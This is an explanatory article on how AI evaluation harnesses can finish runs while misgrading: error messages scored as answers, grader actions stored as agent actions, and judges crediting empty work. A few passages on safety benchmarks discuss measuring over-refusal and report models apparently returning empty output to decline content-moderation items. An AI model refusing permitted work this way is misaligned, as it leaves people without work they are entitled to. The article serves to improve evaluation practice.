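# When an AI evaluation run finishes but its scores are wrong: completion and accuracy in automated evaluation harnesses

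## What an evaluation harness does and what a finished run shows

An evaluation harness is software that puts test questions to an AI model, collects the responses, grades them and reports a score. The questions come from a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with reference answers and a rule for what counts as correct. Companies, researchers and government institutes use the scores to compare models and to argue that a model is capable or safe enough for some purpose. Many people who rely on a score never see the run that produced it. They can infer from the score that the run finished, but a run can finish and report an ordinary-looking score after the harness has graded error messages, misread answers or skipped a third of the questions.

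Before harnesses existed, a researcher who wanted results on ten benchmarks had to write ten scripts or install and debug other people's. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the orchestration problem. Their remedy is the Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), which dates from 2021 and comes from the research group EleutherAI. Each task in lm-eval packages a data source, rules for turning a record into a prompt, a type of request to the model, and rules for processing the output and computing the metric. The user picks a model and a list of tasks, and the library runs the evaluation. Other projects have since built on it, including the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular public ranking of models. Sharing code this way saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one task file affects the results of everyone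 who runs that task.

Language models usually reply in free text, so the harness has to find the final answer in the reply. This step is called extraction, and it often uses pattern matching. The grader judges the answer. It can be a string comparison, a suite of software tests, or a second language model, which engineers call a model judge, an "autograder" or "LLM-as-a-judge". If the model under test works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a browser or a terminal, a separate program called the scaffold manages its calls, tools and context. The score depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

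### One question through five stages

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, treat a benchmark score as the output of five stages, each working on the result of the one before. In their notation, leaving out the subscripts that mark which benchmark is meant:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, P is the prompt specification, and m is the model. I is the inference procedure, which covers everything about how the model generates its reply. E is extraction and scoring, and A is the aggregation rule that turns many verdicts into one number, S. Apart from m, everything that determines S comes from the benchmark and whoever implemented it.

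For example, a 100-question computer-security test might include the question "Which port does HTTPS use by default?", with the options A (21), B (80), C (443) and D (25). The dataset record holds the question, the options and the reference answer, C. The prompt stage takes the question and options and adds an instruction to reply with the option letter, plus any chat formatting the model requires. At the inference stage, the harness sends the model this prompt with a temperature setting (which controls how random the reply is), a maximum length in tokens (pieces of words) and perhaps a stop sequence (a string at which generation halts). The model might reply, "HTTPS runs on port 443, so the answer is C."

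The harness next extracts an answer from the reply. Berriche and colleagues print one pattern-matching extractor that searches in order for an explicit line such as "Answer: C", a line containing only a single letter, a line beginning with an option letter, and any free-standing letter from A to D, starting from the last line. On the invented reply, the first three searches fail and the fourth finds C. The grader compares C with the reference answer and records a 1. The harness then averages that 1 with the other 99 verdicts, and if 70 of those are also 1, it reports 71%.

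Even averaging requires a choice about how to weight the questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a test's 90 questions on networks and 40% of its 10 questions on cryptography. Its average is 76% if every question counts equally, but 60% if the two subjects count equally.

The harness can also score a model without having it write free text. It can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token and take the most probable one as the answer, or it can compare the probabilities of the full answer texts without showing the options. Neither style is a mistake, and both runs finish, but their scores can differ widely. Biderman and colleagues ran both styles with several open models on the Challenge part of ARC, a question-answering benchmark. Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% when the harness compared answer texts and 42.8% when it compared letters. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1%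 to 72.4%, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would score. Changing two lines in a configuration file therefore changed Mistral's lead over Llama from 6.6 points to 29.6 points.

Benchmark documentation often leaves such choices open. Berriche and colleagues list nine settings that a benchmark has to fix, among them the prompt template, the token limit, the stop sequence, the extraction rule and the treatment of unreadable answers. Of the 72 settings across the eight cybersecurity benchmarks they examined, the documentation left 36 undefined. For another 8, the documentation conflicted with the released code or the released pieces conflicted with one another. Only 28 matched. Two careful people could therefore follow the same benchmark's documentation and end up running different tests.

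### Completion, coverage, accuracy, repeatability, validity

This section distinguishes five properties of a run. Completion means that the run reached its end and wrote a score file. Coverage is the share of the benchmark's items that the score is based on. Grading accuracy is the share of items whose recorded verdict matches the one the benchmark's own rule requires, and recording any other verdict is misgrading. A run is repeatable if a second run under the same settings gives the same or nearly the same score. Construct validity means that the test measures what people say it measures. The invented cases below, all for a 100-question test, show how a run can have some of these properties without the others.

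| Holds | Fails | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Coverage | The model's server rejects 40 requests. The harness averages the other 60 and writes the file. |
| Coverage | Grading accuracy | All 100 answers get a verdict, but the extractor reads "Not B, so C" as B. |
| Grading accuracy | Completion | The harness grades 60 answers correctly, then the disk fills up and no score appears. |
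| Repeatability | Grading accuracy | The pattern misses lower-case letters, so every run marks the same 30 right answers wrong. |
| Grading accuracy | Repeatability | Every verdict is right, but the model samples its replies at random and scores 68 on Monday and 74 on Tuesday. |
| The first four | Construct validity | A test of "secure programming" contains only questions about the definitions of terms. |
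| Construct validity | Grading accuracy | Experts choose excellent programming tasks, and a broken test suite passes every submission. |

Repeatability is harder to get than it looks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, wrote a guide for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It points out that outputs vary even at temperature zero, which should remove sampling randomness, because of factors such as how the provider batches requests. Repeatable scores can also be wrong, since a deterministic bug produces the same error on every run. Of the five properties, repeatability may be the easiest to mistake for accuracy.

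The definition of grading accuracy refers to the benchmark's own rule, so a harness that faithfully applies a wrong reference answer has still graded accurately. Berriche and colleagues ran an automated, search-backed check on 998 questions where the majority of models disagreed with the reference answer, and it confirmed 238 errors in the answer key. Fixing such errors is the benchmark maker's job, since changes to the harness can't correct them. Biderman and colleagues make a similar distinction for lm-eval, which they designed to measure consistently across runs and models whether or not a given benchmark is valid.

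### Why a wrong grade seldom stops a run

A large evaluation run makes tens of thousands of calls to a remote model, and some of them will fail because the server times out, a rate limit is reached or a reply arrives empty. If every failure stopped the program, hardly any large run would finish. The harness therefore catches the error on each failed item, substitutes a placeholder value (a zero, a "false" or an empty string) and moves on to the next item. The following stage then receives a value of the type it expects. The averaging code treats a zero from a failed request the same as a zero from a wrong answer, and the mean of the zeros and ones falls between 0 and 100% however many requests failed.

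Berriche and colleagues made this conversion an explicit policy in their harness. They count an empty or unreadable answer from the model as incorrect, and they exclude an item from the calculation if the judge fails, which never happened in their runs. Both rules are defensible, and both turn a fault into input that the next stage accepts without an error.

Misgrading often raises no error. An extractor that picks the wrong letter has still taken in a string and returned a letter, which is all the program requires. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, describe a subtler example in COMET, a tool for scoring translations. Users could set one option to "sparsemax", a mathematical function, and the value passed the configuration check. Two of the tool's model types then failed to forward the setting, so the code used a different function, softmax, and the scores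 departed from the documented behavior without any error message. Zhao and colleagues also observe that conventional software tests end in pass or fail, whereas an evaluation produces a continuous average, in which a fault may look like a small shift in the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly warns evaluators that bugs can alter results in ways "not immediately visible in aggregate statistics".

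Some tools report how many rows failed. Databricks' *Troubleshoot evaluation (MLflow 2)* describes what the company's evaluation tool prints when a model judge cannot grade some rows, for instance because the judge has exceeded its token limit or a row lacks a required field. The output reads "Evaluation completed", which is correct because the run reached its end. The line beneath it reads "k/n contain judge errors", where k is the number of rows with errors and n is the total number of rows. A similar message covers rows on which the model under test failed to respond.

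A user who reads the second line can list the affected rows, run them again and merge the results. But the retry logs its metrics to a new run, so neither run's logged average describes the merged rows. The sample code for retrying judge errors also appears to contain a typo. It searches for columns with "llm_judges" in the name, while the documentation elsewhere uses "llm_judged", so the code as printed would match no error column and select no rows to retry.

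### How much a finished run should change one's mind

The case for treating completion as weak evidence of accuracy goes as follows.

1. A run completes when the program reaches its last step and writes a score file.
2. The program misses its last step only if something halts it, usually a fault that no code catches.
3. Most misgrading halts nothing, either because the code catches the fault and substitutes a legal value or because no fault occurs at all.
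4. So a harness that misgrades finishes nearly as often as one that grades correctly.
5. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only so far as it is likelier under the first than under the second.
6. So the fact that a run finished should hardly move anyone's estimate of whether the grades are right.

Some made-up numbers show how small the effect can be. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new harness seriously misgrades. A faulty harness finishes its run 90% of the time and a sound one 98% of the time. The chance that the harness is faulty and finishes is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.180. The chance that it is sound and finishes is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is faulty, given that it finished, is

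0.180 / (0.180 + 0.784) ≈ 0.187

After the run finishes, the evaluator's estimate of the chance of serious misgrading falls from 20% to about 18.7%. On the same numbers, a crash would have changed the estimate far more, raising it to 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.016), or about 56%.

Watching the harness finish ten times adds little evidence that its scores are right, because all ten runs use the same code, and a grading fault that got through the first run will very likely get through the others. If the runs were independent tests, the chance of a grading fault would fall to a little under 10%.

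An evaluator can also test the harness by giving it a file of answers whose correct score someone has worked out by hand, then checking whether it reports that score. If a faulty harness passes this test only 10% of the time and a sound one 98%, a pass lowers the chance of serious misgrading from 20% to about 2.5%. Completing a run is weaker evidence of accurate scoring, because a faulty harness is much more likely to finish a run than to pass this test.

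Premise 3 is the most open to dispute because it is an empirical claim, while the others are definitions or ordinary probability. It need not hold for every harness. For example, a harness could be written to halt at the first unreadable answer. If a faulty harness of this kind finished only 30% of the time, finishing would lower the probability of a fault from 20% to about 7%, which is real evidence. But halting this way only catches faults that leave a visible mark, and the run would still finish if the extractor misread an answer as B. Premise 3 also probably becomes truer as a harness ages. Developers can't get any score from a program that crashes, so they fix crashes first, and the faults that survive years of use tend to be ones that don't stop a run.

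### What users of 57 harnesses reported

Zhao and colleagues conducted the broadest study so far of what goes wrong in practice. They gathered 57 open-source harnesses from a community-maintained list and GitHub keyword searches, keeping only recently active projects with at least 500 stars. From these they collected 19,638 issues, which are public reports of bugs, requests and questions from users. Two of the researchers labeled a random sample of 377 issues by hand, then they calibrated a language model against those labels and used it to classify the rest. The 16,560 issues that concerned running evaluations each received one stage and one root cause.

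Two of the ten root causes relate directly to misgrading. An "algorithmic error" means that the code runs but gives incorrect results because a metric, scoring function or aggregation is flawed. A "validation gap" means that the code fails to check its inputs, outputs or state properly. Algorithmic errors made up 8.3% of all classified issues, or roughly 1,370 reports, and validation gaps made up 17.2%. At the assessment stage, where the harness grades, the two together made up nearly half of issues, with algorithmic errors at 25.9% and validation gaps at 22.5%. Algorithmic errors made up only 0.9% of issues at the installation stage.

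Missing features (24.3%) and poor documentation (20.3%) headed the overall list, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main engineering burden is getting evaluations to run at all rather than computing metrics. This seems right as an account of what users complain about, but it doesn't show that wrong scores are rare. A failed installation stops everyone who tries it, which gives them all a reason to file a report. A wrong score doesn't stop anyone, so it gets reported only if someone notices it, and that usually requires a second source for the number. The researchers caution that their counts measure frequency and not severity, and that users who give up at installation never reach the grading stage. The labels are also somewhat rough, since the two human annotators agreed on the root cause in 78% of cases and a report with several causes was labeled with just one. So the 8.3% doesn't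 measure the share of harness faults that corrupt scores or the chance that any given run is wrong.

The individual cases are perhaps more instructive than the percentages. One concerns a metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library for comparing a predicted region of an image with the true region. The metric, intersection over union, should divide the correctly marked pixels by all the pixels that appear in either region:

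IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the pixels correctly marked, FP those wrongly marked and FN those missed. The library's code left FP out of the denominator, so it computed recall instead. Suppose a model marks 80 pixels correctly, misses 20 and wrongly marks 100 more. The correct score is 80/200 = 0.40, but the faulty code gives 80/100 = 0.80. A model that marked the whole image would score a perfect 1. The code returned plausible numbers and raised no errors, and the fault was found only when a user checked it against another implementation.

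In another case, lm-eval gave Llama-3.1-8B scores near 1.0 on every summarization task in LongBench, a benchmark of long texts. The tasks use ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches a reference summary, so a score near 1 means an almost verbatim match. The scores were so high that a user suspected an error after comparing them with published results.

The BBQ case had no such warning sign. BBQ tests models for social bias, and the correct answer to many of its questions is "unknown". The lm-eval code for the task assumed that the "unknown" answers were at fixed positions in a list. That assumption was false for a dataset with a different distribution of answers, and the code silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers. The harness was consistent with its own assumptions, so an internal consistency check would not have found the error.

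Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, report a fault of this kind in their own harness, which they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. The harness had 3,700 lines of code, with a Python client and a Go server. One parameter had different meanings in the client and the server. A default value on one side masked the verdict computed on the other, and the harness recorded every script failure as a success. They missed the bug in unit tests, which check single functions, in integration tests, which check that the parts work together, and when reading the output. They found it only by examining the database forensically.

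This is one harness, described briefly by its builders, who do not give the size of the error in the scores. It is still a strong counterexample, because they tested their software in the ordinary way and the tests passed. In the same project, they also suspected the harness when scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, but those scores were correct. The AI agent chose the same component every time, and that component limited the result.

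### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Nobody can calculate a rate of misgrading from issue trackers, because the number of unreported faults is unknown. An audit comes closer, since the auditors choose the benchmarks first and then inspect every stage of each one. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They ran ten models on them: two proprietary models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general open-weight models and four specialized for cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the procedure once from the documentation and once from the released code, and noted where the two disagreed. Then, where possible, they changed one setting at a time and measured the effect on the score.

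They did this in two main ways. In re-scoring, they kept the model's stored answers and changed only a later step, such as the extraction rule, so any change in the score must come from that step. In re-generation, they changed something that affects the answers themselves, such as the prompt or the token limit, and had to collect new ones. The cause of a score change is then less certain, because a hosted model can change while keeping the same name, and new outputs may differ for other reasons.

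The auditors identified 15 failure modes, meaning recurring features of a procedure that can change scores with no change in the model's ability. They checked all eight benchmarks for each failure mode and found 34 of the 120 possible cases, with at least two in every benchmark. In the worst cases, a single setting moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Once the auditors had filled in the settings that the documentation left open, all the original procedures returned a score for all ten models, so completion didn't show which scores were sound.

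The rankings changed when the auditors built a harness that handles the nine settings the same way wherever the benchmark's meaning allows. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, and the exception was GPT-5.4. Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new orders is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was −0.47 on MMLU-CS (100 questions), 0.03 on SecEval (2,189 questions) and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. On MMLU-CS, all four specialized models fell by three to seven places, while Google's general-purpose Gemma-4 rose by six.

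Chance in the selection of questions does not explain the shifts. The auditors resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every shift of three ranks or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But they did not measure how much scores vary when the same model answers the same questions again.

Benchmarks designed to test the same skill also disagreed. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both contain a task on rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and another on attributing attacks to known groups. Kendall's tau-b, another measure of agreement between rankings, has a maximum of 1. Between the two benchmarks' rankings of the same ten models, it was only 0.29 for the severity task and 0.24 for the attribution task. The auditors attribute this largely to incompatible scoring conventions, such as whether a partly right answer gets partial credit.

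The rank shifts show that the order of the models depends on the procedure, but they do not by themselves show that the standardized ranking is the right one. The auditors name four of their own choices on which reasonable people could differ, including how to extract answers and how to count unreadable ones. They also used GPT-5.4 as the judge, although it was one of the models under test. This turned out to be a minor problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-graded the stored answers of the other nine models on 22 of the 23 tasks, agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts, and also put GPT-5.4 first.

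Average scores rose on all eight benchmarks under the standardized harness, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points. Part of the gain comes from a judge that accepts a correct answer in any format. The auditors found that none of the eight benchmarks sets out to test formatting, though some would call such a judge lenient. Overall, the original procedures seem to have understated these models' abilities, whereas Gilda and Gilda's bug inflated their scores. An understated score is a nuisance for someone choosing a security assistant, but it gives false reassurance to someone who takes a low score on a cybersecurity test as a sign that a model could not do much harm.

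## Text in the record that is not the model's answer

A harness grades whatever text is in the field reserved for the model's answer. If that text is an error message, the extractor searches it for an answer and the grader marks the result. Even a perfect extractor and grader can't correct this, because the model gave no answer to recover.

In this section, a genuine response is text that the model under test produced, that is complete, and that replies to the item as the benchmark specifies it. The first condition excludes text from other sources, such as the hosting service, the harness or the grader. The second excludes output that something outside the model cut short. The third excludes replies to a question other than the intended one, and text that replies to nothing. A response can be genuine whatever its quality, so wrong answers count, as do refusals that the model itself wrote.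 Anything else stored as the answer is non-response content, which falls into six main classes.

| Class | Typical content | Why it fails the test | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service error | A status code and an explanation | The model did not write it | Status code of the request |
| Empty completion | An empty string | It contains no reply | Stop reason, filter flag, prompt |
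| Cut-off output | Half a line of reasoning | It is incomplete | Token limit and stop sequence |
| Filter block | A notice from the provider, or nothing | The model did not write it | Filter flag in the service's metadata |
| Echo or placeholder | Words copied from the prompt | It replies to nothing | Comparison with the prompt |
| Harness or grader text | A default value, a reference answer, a replayed action | The model did not write it | Record of who wrote each entry |

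The classes overlap. The same empty string can result from a filter, a stop sequence, a token limit or a model that ended its turn immediately. Echoes are the most debatable class, because the model did write them.

### 2,189 error messages and a score of 0.3%

SecEval is a set of multiple-choice security questions, 927 of which have more than one correct option. The prompt asks for letters only, and the benchmark limits the output to five tokens, which seems enough for a reply such as "ABD". Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 under that limit as part of their audit and traced where its score came from.

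1. The harness sent each of the 2,189 questions to GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, with the limit set to five tokens.
2. The service accepts no limit below 16 for this model. It rejected every request with status code 400, which marks an invalid request, and a message stating the minimum. GPT-5.4 generated nothing.
3. The evaluator stored the text of each error message as the model's response.
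4. The extractor scanned the error messages for the letters A to D.
5. On a handful of questions, the letters it found happened to match the reference answer, and the scorer marked those questions correct.
6. The harness averaged the verdicts and reported an accuracy of 0.3%, which corresponds to six or seven questions.

When the auditors raised the limit to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. The earlier error messages had included both the fault and its remedy. The score went wrong at the third step, when the evaluator put these messages in a field that the later stages read as an answer.

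A score of 0.3% is suspicious because picking one of the 15 possible letter combinations at random would score about 6.7%. It didn't stand out much on this benchmark, though, because GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.4% under the original procedure and Gemma-4 scored 9.5%. The same fault could be harder to spot on a test with one correct letter per question. If the extractor found a C in every error message and the correct letters were evenly spread, the harness would report 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

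The audit's comparison of rankings seems to leave this fault out. In it, GPT-5.4 moved zero places on SecEval when the auditors standardized the procedure. With the 0.3% score, GPT-5.4 would have started last of the ten models and finished first, so the auditors must have ranked it by the repaired score. That was sensible, but the rank shifts therefore understate how far a rejected request can move a model.

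### A newline and a placeholder

In RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, the service was set to stop generating at the first newline. This works for a model that puts its answer on the first line, but Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning contains a newline before any part of the answer. The service therefore stopped early and returned an empty string, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five tasks. After Berriche and colleagues repaired the procedure, the model's scores ranged from 81.4% to 90.1%, with a mean of 85.9%.

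To fix the problem, the auditors removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and stripped the reasoning before looking for the answer. Together, these changes raised the score by 85.9 points, though the stop sequence alone was enough to cause the zero. The stop sequence affected only one of the ten models, so testing the harness on the other nine would have given no reason to suspect it.

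The problem in CyberMetric came from the prompt, which ends by telling the model to reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Six of the ten models followed this instruction. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions, and Primus-Nemotron returned nothing on 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404 questions, often repeating it until it ran out of tokens. On 343 questions, Primus-Merged continued writing the instruction instead of answering. The extractor accepts only the letters A to D after "ANSWER:", so it found no answer in these responses, and the scorer marked the questions wrong.

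| Model | Score with the placeholder | Score under the standardized procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec | 1.0% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4 | 4.0% | 95.2% |
| Primus-Merged | 17.2% | 86.0% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 19.2% | 93.4% |

The median score of the six unaffected models was 91.9%. The standardized procedure also uses a different extractor and grader, so the placeholder is not the only difference between the two columns. However, the auditors found no recoverable answer in any of the rejected outputs, so a better extractor alone could not have helped.

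Reading a format instruction is arguably a skill, so Foundation-Sec's 1.0% is useful information for a company that plans to put the model behind a program that sends prompts of this kind. But CyberMetric reports its score as a measure of security knowledge, and whether four models displayed any depended on a single letter in the prompt. The sampling settings also mattered. CyberMetric's documentation calls for some randomness in the replies, but its released code leaves the setting at a default that always picks the most likely token. With the documented setting, Primus-Merged answered far more often and scored 57.2% instead of 17.2% on the same questions with the same prompt.

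The benchmark's placeholder also happened to make the fault easier to recognize. If the instruction had given "ANSWER: A" as its example, the extractor would have read each copied placeholder as a choice of A. Gemma-4 would then have been marked correct whenever it copied the placeholder and the correct answer was A, and its score would have looked like weak performance instead of a fault.

### Actions the agent never took

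When the model works as an agent, its answer includes its actions, and the record of a task is a trajectory, a list of messages and tool calls. Other programs may write to the same list. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the published trajectories of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) for TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles flight reservations for a simulated customer. Of 2,334 public records, 68% contained the grader's actions stored as the agent's. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference sequence of actions.

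TAU-bench carries out each action on the airline's database with a function that also appends the action to a list. To work out what the database should look like at the end of an episode, the grader resets the data and runs the reference actions through the same function, which appends them to the same list. HAL then saves the whole list, including the reference actions, as the actions the agent took.

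Suppose a customer asks to change a flight. The agent looks up the reservation, decides it can't help and transfers the customer to a human. The reference solution looks up the reservation, searches for flights and updates the booking. The stored record would show a lookup, a transfer, a second lookup, a search and an update. A reader would conclude that the agent changed its mind after the transfer and solved the task, even though the recorded reward is a failing one.

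Liu found the grader's actions by matching each record against the tool calls in the raw model logs. These actions usually come at the end of the record, but with HAL's general-purpose agent they can appear in the middle, because the harness adds the agent's closing message after the grader has run. In the first version of the audit, Liu looked for reference actions only at the end of each record and so missed 73 episodes.

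Liu replayed the stored actions for tasks whose reference solution has at least two substantive steps, and the replay reproduced the recorded reward in 70% of cases. After Liu removed the grader's actions, the figure rose to 92%. The grader's actions distort the record of what the agent did, not the reward. A researcher who counts an agent's actions, trains a new model on successful trajectories, or searches trajectories for forbidden steps would partly be studying the grader, especially in episodes where the agent took the fewest actions.

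Liu proposes tagging each entry with its author (the agent, the simulated user or the grader) and either running the grader's replay in a separate environment or writing it to a separate list. The tag must be added when the entry is written. HAL's maintainers have confirmed the fault and now advise users to remove the reference actions, but the archive has no tags, so each user has to work out which entries are reference actions.

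A similar fault can hide errors in a benchmark. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, built a tool that searches saved evaluation results for signs of such errors. They ran it on three models' answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. One of its checks flags a question if every readable answer is the same option and that option differs from the reference answer, which may mean that the reference answer is wrong.

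An early version of the tool filled in model answers from the reference answers. An answer copied from the key can't disagree with it, so the check flagged only 12 questions. After the team fixed the bug, it flagged 134. Degtiarev and colleagues stress that these are only candidates for human review, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of their three models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% if their errors were unrelated. Still, a reviewer working from the first list would have missed more than a hundred of the candidates.

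### Capability, harmful compliance and over-refusal

What a non-response does to a score depends on the verdict it receives by default. Let s be the score on genuine responses, f the share of items with a non-response, and d the value that the scorer assigns to a non-response, either 0 or 1. If the failures strike at random, the reported score is

reported = (1 − f) × s + f × d

A capability score is the share of tasks the model gets right. A harmful-compliance score is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with, so lower is safer. An over-refusal score is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. The invented figures below show what happens to each score if 40% of requests fail.

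| Score | On genuine responses | Default for a non-response | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | Wrong (0) | 48% |
| Harmful compliance | 30% | No harmful content (0) | 18% |
| Over-refusal | 10% | Refusal (1) | 46% |
| Over-refusal | 10% | Not a refusal (0) | 6% |

The same outage makes the model look less capable and less dangerous. Its effect on measured over-refusal depends on the grader. A grader that checks whether the user received help would count an error message as a refusal, while one that searches for apologies probably would not. The formula also assumes that the evaluator keeps non-responses in the calculation, and dropping them causes other problems.

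Like the understated cybersecurity scores described earlier, the capability and harmful-compliance scores both err toward making the model look less dangerous, and people are least likely to question a reassuring result. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that six of the defects found in its own measuring code inflated apparent safety, including one that read an echo as a refusal. Sending harmless requests through the same harness is a partial safeguard, because a model that seems to refuse nearly half of them, as in the third row of the table, would prompt someone to look at the records.

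Whether a request fails can depend on its content. A provider's filter blocks harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, and presumably blocks the most blatant requests most often. The remaining genuine responses come from a milder set of requests, so the formula no longer describes the result.

Recent benchmarks treat blocks and errors differently. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates refusals written by the model from what it calls system-level refusals, where the system returns an error message or no output. Both count toward its "non-harmful rate". GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of its non-harmful results were refusals of either kind. The open models in the comparison never triggered an error message and showed no sign of a filter, so comparing their rates with GPT-5's compares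 models alone with a model and its surrounding safeguards.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests security agents. It counts a reply as a refusal if the reply contains an apology or policy phrase and makes no tool call, or if the provider reports that its content filter intervened. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, these attempts count as failures in the capability score, and the refusal rate appears beside it, which lets readers see how much of a low score might reflect unwillingness or a filter. The phrase detector is a heuristic, however, and the first detected refusal ends the attempt. If an agent wrote "I'm sorry, that command failed" without making a tool call in the same reply, the harness could cut it off before it tried another command, creating an incomplete response.

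Labels for empty output need the most caution. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of content moderation, excludes two open models, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-oss 20B, from its main analysis because they so often failed to give a readable answer. The smaller model failed on more than 90% of items. *GMP* attributes the failures to safety training triggered by the offensive material, and reports that the most common form of refusal was an empty or null response. That may be right, since models often decline such material. But Qwen3.6 also returned only empty strings on RedSage-Bench, and the cause there was a newline. Evaluators should at least check why the service stopped and whether the same model answers harmless items under the same settings before they call an empty string a refusal.

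### Credit for doing nothing

Non-responses can also raise a capability score if the benchmark's rule or the judge counts them as passes. In TAU-bench, the grader compares the database after the agent's episode with the database after the reference actions. Some reference solutions only read from the database. For example, if a customer wants a refund that the airline's policy forbids, the agent should check the booking and decline, which leaves the database unchanged. On such a task, an agent that crashes on its first step scores zero, because TAU-bench grades an episode only if it formally ends. But an agent that transfers the customer to a human without looking anything up ends the episode and also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes unless the task separately requires it to state some piece of information.

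Liu notes this rule and adds that Zhu and colleagues had already reported, in a 2025 checklist for agent benchmarks, that TAU-bench counts empty responses as successes. The harness graded accurately in the sense defined earlier, but the rule is flawed because it checks only the end state and so can't distinguish an agent that declined a request from one that never read it. An idle agent correctly fails write tasks, where the reference solution changes the database, but it can score higher on a benchmark with more read-only tasks.

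A model judge can give too much credit even where the rule is strict. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; neither is the Liu who audited HAL) tested 42 models on 233 agent tasks, and a model judge graded some of the tasks against a list of criteria. In pilot runs, the judge sometimes gave positive scores to empty outputs, to runs in which the agent did nothing substantial, and to runs that lacked the required file.

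The team therefore added a second check. Fixed rules flagged positive scores that had little evidence to support them, based on simple features of the run, such as how many characters the agent had written, whether it had called a tool and whether it had written a file. A second judge from a different model family then reviewed the flagged scores. Of 4,096 gradings that involved the first judge, the rules flagged 182. The second judge found 143 of those scores unsupported, about 3.5% of the 4,096, and set them to zero. Most of the 143 cases involved agents that had written plenty of text without completing the task.

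In the largest group, with 86 cases, agents repeated the same steps until they used up their 32,000 tokens of context. The judge gave them credit even though their output was cut off and the task was unfinished. In another 20 cases, the agent wrote something that looked like a tool call but ran nothing. One model wrote a correct answer inside what appeared to be a command to save a file, and the judge awarded full marks even though no file existed.

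In 26 cases, the judge mistook text in its own instructions for the model's answer. One task asked for values in a table that didn't fit the general pattern, and the model replied that it detected no anomalies. The judge's instructions included the reference answer, which named two anomalies, and the judge praised the model for identifying both. Degtiarev and colleagues found a similar fault in their own tool, where the reference answer also took the place of the model's answer. Here, though, the substitution happened inside the judge. The model's response was stored accurately, so checking the record for foreign text would not have revealed the error.

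The 3.5% probably understates how often this judge gave undeserved credit. The second judge checked only the cases that the rules flagged, so an unsupported score for a run that looked busy could have gone undetected. The rate is also specific to the setup. Models that the team ran locally accounted for 124 of the 143 cases, including every case in the two groups with loops and imitation tool calls.

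### Filters, spent budgets and missing options

The definition of a genuine response gives a clear verdict on an error message from a server. Other cases take more thought.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot with a filter in front of it, and the filter blocks a request for dangerous biological information. The user receives a notice that the model did not write. What to record depends on what is being tested. In a test of the chatbot, the block is a genuine response because the filter is part of the system. If the test is of the model, the block doesn't show what the model would have written, which matters if the company also offers the model to some customers without the filter.

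*BioDisclose* (2026), which measures how much dangerous biomedical detail models disclose, handles this case well. Its main analysis covers the complete deployed system and gives blocked requests the lowest disclosure level. It also reports how often blocks occurred and repeats the analysis without them, so readers can choose the figure that fits their question. This approach works only if the harness can distinguish blocks from other failures. An overloaded server also discloses no dangerous information, but it is not a reliable safeguard because the outage is temporary.

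A second hard case is a reasoning model that uses up its token limit before it states an answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 62,808 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks and excluded 625 empty ones, 519 of which had reached the output limit. The planned limit was 1,024 tokens for direct questions and 2,048 for the more elaborate setups, but a configuration error applied 1,024 to all of them.

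Empty responses made up only 1% of the total, but a token limit rarely affects all models equally. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, may be a more drastic example. Its SecEval score rose from 0.4% to 72.6% under the standardized procedure. Berriche and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but a limit of five tokens leaves almost no tokens for reasoning.

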